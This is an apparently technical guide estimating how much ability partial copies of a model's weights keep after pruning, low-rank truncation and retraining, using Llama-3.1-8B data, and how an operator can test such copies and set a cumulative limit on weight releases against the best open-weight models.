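Llama-3.1-8B is a good model for a worked estimate because researchers have cut and retrained it in many ways. It has 32 layers and 8.03 billion parameters, of which the embedding and output matrices hold 525 million each. The estimate covers five partial copies, and all but the last include both matrices in full. Where the maker of a copy could choose which parts to include, the estimate assumes they chose well, because anyone setting a limit has to plan for that.

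### Five copies of one model

A short run uses up to a billion tokens, and a large run uses about 500 billion tokens of web text. For a copy with half the layers, the large run takes about 1.4 × 10²² operations, or about 1,260 days on one A100 processor at 40% of its rated speed. "Choosing" is the share of the intact model's score that the copy keeps on multiple-choice tests, corrected for chance. "Writing" is the share it keeps on written mathematics and code. Bold figures are measurements on this model, italic figures are extrapolations, and the word in brackets is the confidence in the entry. The fourth copy, which keeps half the layers, selected by testing, is included for comparison.

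| Copy | Parameters held | Test | Untouched | After a short run | After a large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 64 in every layer matrix | 15% (2% without embeddings) | Choosing | *0%* (high) | *0–5%* (medium) | *30–45%* (low) |
| | | Writing | *0%* (high) | *0%* (high) | *under 10%* (low) |
| Half the layer weights, by low-rank truncation | 57% | Choosing | *0–5%* (high) | **25%** (medium) | *83–95%* (low) |
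| | | Writing | *0%* (high) | *under 25%* (medium) | *35–80%* (low) |
| First half of the layers | 57% | Choosing | *0–3%* (high) | *10–50%* (low) | *83–88%* (medium) |
| | | Writing | *0%* (high) | *under 20%* (low) | *30–50%* (low) |
| For comparison: half the layers, chosen by testing | 57% | Choosing | **3%** (high) | *20–60%* (low) | **88%** (high) |
| | | Writing | *0%* (high) | *under 25%* (low) | **34–49%** (medium) |
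| All but four layers | 89% | Choosing | *50–90%* (low) | *85–95%* (medium) | *90–100%* (medium) |
| | | Writing | *0–50%* (low) | *about 80%* (medium) | *80–100%* (low) |
| All layers, no embedding or output matrix | 87% | Choosing | *0%* (high) | *10–70%* (low) | *80–100%* (low) |
| | | Writing | *0%* (high) | *0–50%* (low) | *60–100%* (low) |

The evidence is best for the comparison rows. Xu and colleagues removed the 16 consecutive layers that Meta's released model needed least. Its average on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 74.0 to 35.4, one point above guessing. Retraining raised it to 61.9 after 10 billion tokens and 69.2 after 500 billion. A new 16-layer model that started from random weights reached 49.8 and 67.3 with the same training. A copy of the first half of the layers, which nobody selected to preserve performance, should therefore score between 67.3 and 69.2 after 500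 billion tokens. The holder could have had nearly all of that ability without the leak by training a new model.

The written figures for half the layers come from the Minitron model that Shrestha and colleagues tested. Cutting the layers lowered its accuracy on one-digit sums from 58% to 13%, and retraining on 94 billion tokens did not reverse the loss. Confidence is only medium because further training on mathematics and code might have raised the scores.

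The 25% for the low-rank half comes from a copy of the instruction-tuned version that was retrained on instructions. Qwen3-8B kept 54% after the same treatment, so the figure could be quite different for another model of this size. No one seems to have published a large run on a low-rank copy. The low end of the range in the table is what a new model of that size would reach, and the high end is the best result that Xu and colleagues got from any structured cut of half the parameters, an average of about 72.

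The low-rank studies don't go down to rank 64. Xu and colleagues' two-layer copy is a rough guide to the large run, since it also consists mostly of its embedding and output matrices. It averaged 48.1 after 50 billion tokens, and a new model of the same shape averaged 48.3. Someone with the rank-64 copy would probably get a small, weak model that gains almost nothing from the original.

The copy that lacks four layers is the main concern. Its 80% estimate for written work after a short retraining run lies between Llama's measured results for three and six missing layers. The estimates without retraining are much less certain because they depend heavily on which four layers are missing. If those include the first one or two, even the figures after retraining could be near zero.

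Apart from the zeros, the entries in the last two rows are guesses. The holder has to supply about a billion missing numbers before the copy can run. Each row of an embedding matrix is trained only when its token occurs in the training text. In a billion tokens, each of this model's 128,000 vocabulary entries would occur about 7,800 times on average, but a rare one might occur only a handful of times. A short training run would presumably restore common words well before rare names and symbols. If a related public model has the same vocabulary, the holder can use its matrices and skip most of this work.

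### Comparison with the best open-weight model

Anyone can download Llama-3.1-8B, and Meta released the far stronger Llama 3.1 405B with it, so a partial copy of the 8B model would add nothing to what people already have. The estimate is useful for a closed model that leads the field.

Raschka found that several major open-weight releases were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon Ergo) behind the closed frontier on the day their weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind a month later. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so the date of a comparison matters.

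The operator needs both models' scores on the same test, because a gap in days can't be converted into a retention figure. If the closed model scores 0.80 and the best downloadable model scores 0.70, a copy is worth having only if it keeps more than 87.5% of the closed model's score.

By that standard, the rank-64 copy falls short at every budget. The two half-size copies fall short after a short run, and probably still fall short on written work after a large one. The large run might bring them up to the threshold on multiple-choice tests, but the holder could instead train the downloadable model on the same 500 billion tokens. The copy without four layers comes close after a short run, and both it and the copy without embeddings could pass the threshold after a large one.

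The threshold is lower where the closed models' lead is longer. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, is six to seven months behind. If the downloadable model scored 0.60 on a cyber test where the closed model scored 0.80, the threshold would be 75%, and the copy without four layers might pass it after a short run. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. An operator that uses only public tests could therefore underestimate its model's lead and set the limit too high.

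A long retraining run also uses up the lead. If the partial copy of a frontier model uses 50 billion parameters per token, training it on 500 billion tokens takes 1.5 × 10²³ operations. That would take about 70 days on 200 A100 processors, which is most of a 93-day lead. This would not be a problem for a holder with thousands of processors or for the holder of a model that its developer has not released.

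A copy that performs worse than the best downloadable model adds little general ability, but it may still do harm. The shapes of its matrices reveal the number of layers and experts and the size of the vocabulary, which a competitor may find valuable. The copy may also contain rare knowledge that no open model has. A copy made of whole layers is more likely to contain such knowledge than a low-rank copy, because reducing the rank tends to destroy factual recall early. An operator who worries about particular facts should test for them directly, asking each question several times.

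### Why a frontier model may behave differently

Most of the table is based on one dense 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. A current frontier model is larger, was trained for longer and to reason at length, and is probably a mixture of experts. Some of these differences raise the estimate and others lower it.

The evidence on size is mixed. Large Llama models have tolerated cuts better than small ones, and *COMPACT* (2025), a paper on a method that removes feed-forward units and rare vocabulary, notes that most pruning methods work better as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a reason for caution. They tested models on sentences in which two people go to a shop and one of them gives the other a drink, where the model has to supply the right name. They disabled the attention heads that look up the name and measured how far the right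 name's lead over the wrong one shrank. If D is the contribution they removed, the loss that remains at the output is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here R is the help from heads that normally suppress the answer and now suppress it less, B is the extra contribution of all other parts, and N is a small effect of the final rescaling step. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the same damage, D = 0.5. The rest of the network made up for all of the damage in the 410-million-parameter model, but 0.38 of the 0.5 remained in the 12-billion-parameter model. Rounding the heads' weights to four bits and removing heads produced the same trend.

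This result is consistent with the better scores of large Llama models. Gupta and colleagues deliberately made the damage equal, whereas the same percentage cut may do less damage to a larger model. Their experiment also covers only one narrow skill. But it means that an operator can't take a small model's tolerance as a safe upper limit for a large one, or the reverse.

Longer training of the original model seems to make a cut-down copy worse if the copy isn't retrained. Xu and colleagues made the same cuts to Meta's model, which was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, and to a model of the same shape that they had trained on 200 billion. The table shows average scores right after each model lost half its parameters.

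| What they removed | Meta's model | Model trained on 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | 68.6 |
| Half the layers | 35.4 | 41.5 |
| Width, chosen by activity | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| Attention heads and feed-forward units | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| Layers and width, by the *Sheared LLaMA* method | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 67.0 | 64.3 |

Meta's model started more than five points ahead and ended behind after three of the four structured cuts. The two models' training text also differed, so training length may not be the only cause. Retraining removed the disadvantage, with the half-depth copy of Meta's model 1.2 points ahead after 10 billion tokens and 1.1 points ahead after 500 billion. For a heavily trained model, the untouched column of the estimate may therefore be too high, but there is no similar reason to lower the retrained columns.

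Reasoning models lose more capability than ordinary models when weights are removed, though part of the loss is easy to avoid. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, set half the individual weights of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to zero. When they used web pages as calibration text, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, fell from 93.6% to 74.4%, and the test took almost six times as long because its answers became long and rambling. When they used the model's own reasoning instead, it scored 90.0%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 83.2% to 35.6% with web pages and to 66.4% with its own reasoning.

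*To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines how such models fail, using problems that an intact 7-billion-parameter model had solved. When the share of weights set to zero rose from 50% to 60%, the share of answers that never ended rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share of wrong final answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. In 41% of the unfinished answers at 60%, the model had already found the right result, typically about an eighth of the way through, but kept repeating itself. Quadrupling the length limit recovered almost nothing. Adding a fixed vector to the running vector during generation, without retraining, helped more answers finish and raised accuracy.

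Both papers cover the mildest kind of cut, which removes individual weights and leaves every layer in place. Removing whole layers does more lasting harm to long reasoning, as Qwen3-8B's collapse on competition problems showed. The 80% estimate for written work with four layers missing is therefore probably too high for a reasoning model on hard problems. But an assessor who marks every unfinished answer as a failure may miss ability that someone holding the copy could recover with little effort.

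The estimate could be far too low for a mixture-of-experts model, since Kimi-K2 can still write code about as well with a well-chosen half of its experts removed. The operator of such a model should therefore add copies with missing experts to the five copies in the table.

The optimizer probably matters less. The low-rank entries may be slightly high for models trained with Muon, which deteriorate quickly under heavy cuts, and too low for models trained to be compressible. Dolatabadi and colleagues improved perplexity at a fixed compression setting by up to 55.9% with *NuMuon*.

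### How an operator can measure it

With so much uncertainty, an operator should use the five-copy table to decide what to test first. The operator has the whole model, so it can build the proposed copies and measure them.

Weight statistics can suggest which matrices to examine first, but they can't replace a test. Mingxue Xu found that the share of parameters kept, multiplied by the average stable rank, was among the best predictors of how much accuracy a low-rank copy loses. The prediction worked well for copies made with ASVD but poorly for plain truncation, where even the best formula had a correlation of only 0.28 with the results.

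The operator should build each copy as well as it can, using calibration text close to the abilities of concern. It should also build the raw version that would leave the protected environment. Each copy should include everything that has already left. If one team has taken out ten layers and another wants to take out low-rank versions of the rest, the test copy should contain both.

The score from a single retraining budget is a poor guide to what a larger budget would achieve. *TraceNAS* (2026) cut Llama-2-7B to 2.7 billion parameters and reports average scores of 60.7, 62.8 and 63.1 after 10, 20 and 50 billion tokens. The first doubling added 2.1 points. At that rate the remaining tokens should have added 2.7 more, but they added 0.3. By contrast, the half-depth copy of Xu and colleagues gained 2.9 points between 10 and 50 billion tokens, and the same rate per doubling predicts 69.0 at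 500 billion, close to the actual 69.2. Two budgets are enough to estimate the gain per doubling, and a third shows whether it holds at larger budgets. Reasonable choices are 10 million tokens, a billion, and, if well-funded holders are a concern, 10 billion or more.

The tests should focus on written reasoning and the abilities that raise concern, since a badly damaged copy can still score well on multiple-choice questions. For a reasoning model, the operator should allow long answers, count the unfinished ones separately, and then repeat the test while making the copy give a final answer partway through. The difference between the two scores is ability that a holder might recover without training.

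### Setting the limit

For each test t, let s_t(q) be the best score that any tested copy of total size q reaches at any budget, and let o_t be the score of the best downloadable model after the same retraining. The operator finds the largest size q* such that s_t(q) stays below o_t for every test and for every tested size up to q*. The limit is then

$$q_{\text{limit}} = m\,q^{*}$$

where m is a safety factor below 1. The condition has to hold for every smaller size as well, because a smaller set of layers sometimes scores higher than a larger one.

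Past results from low-rank methods give an idea of how small m should be. Wang and colleagues report a perplexity of 9.07 for a copy of LLaMA-7B at a 40% compression rate, by which they mean the share of parameters kept. They call this a 78.7% improvement on the best earlier SVD method, which implies an earlier perplexity of about 43. This is close to the 42.30 that the *SVD-LLM* preprint gives for the same share. By interpolation, the preprint's method would need to keep about 73% of the parameters to reach 9.07, so the size needed for that perplexity fell by almost half in the 11 months between the two papers. Lucas and colleagues similarly closed most of the gap to the intact model by changing only the calibration text.

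A factor of one half would have only just covered that year of progress. Perplexity overstates some improvements, and a holder with only raw components can't use methods that need the full model. But a released copy stays released while methods improve, and the operator's own attempts at compression are unlikely to be the best possible. One half therefore seems a sensible upper bound for m, with a smaller value for a model that will stay ahead of open models for a long time.

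Suppose tests on Llama-3.1-8B showed that copies up to rank 512 in every layer matrix stayed below the threshold. With m at one half, the cumulative limit would be rank 256, which four non-overlapping releases of rank 64 would use up. Each release holds about 168 million numbers, so the four together take 1.3 GB in 16-bit form. A limit expressed only in bytes would also allow a 1.3 GB copy of 2.7 billion of the model's weights in 4-bit form, which is a third of the model. The operator therefore has to record what each file contains (ranks, layers, experts, adapters) and assume that any file it can't inspect is packed as efficiently as possible.

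The operator should date the limit because new developments can change it. A new open-weight model can raise the threshold and justify a looser limit, while a better compression method or a public relative of the protected model can justify a tighter one. The operator should repeat the tests whenever one of these appears and before any release that would use a large part of the remaining allowance.

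### Common errors

- Trusting perplexity. Across the low-rank copies that Mingxue Xu tested, its correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag down to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Gupta and colleagues cite a case in which rounding the weights of Gemma-2-2B improved perplexity but degraded 18.7% of the model's active internal features.
- Counting each release separately. Different teams may each stay within a limit that they exceed together.
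- Taking a collapsed copy for a dead one. One narrowed copy that Xu and colleagues made had a perplexity of 24,687 on web text after the cut. After 50 billion tokens of retraining, it averaged 66.3 on the multiple-choice tests, about two points below its intact original.
- Relying on an average. Two models with the same accuracy can get different questions right, so a copy may keep the one ability that matters while its average falls.
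- Confusing the share removed with the share kept. Anyone who read the 40% of Wang and colleagues as the share removed would badly underestimate their method.
- Comparing a retrained copy with an open model that has had no retraining. This makes the leak look more valuable than it is.
- Testing only the copy that someone proposes to release. The holder may already have earlier releases, a public relative or paid access to the full model, and the test copy should have the same help.
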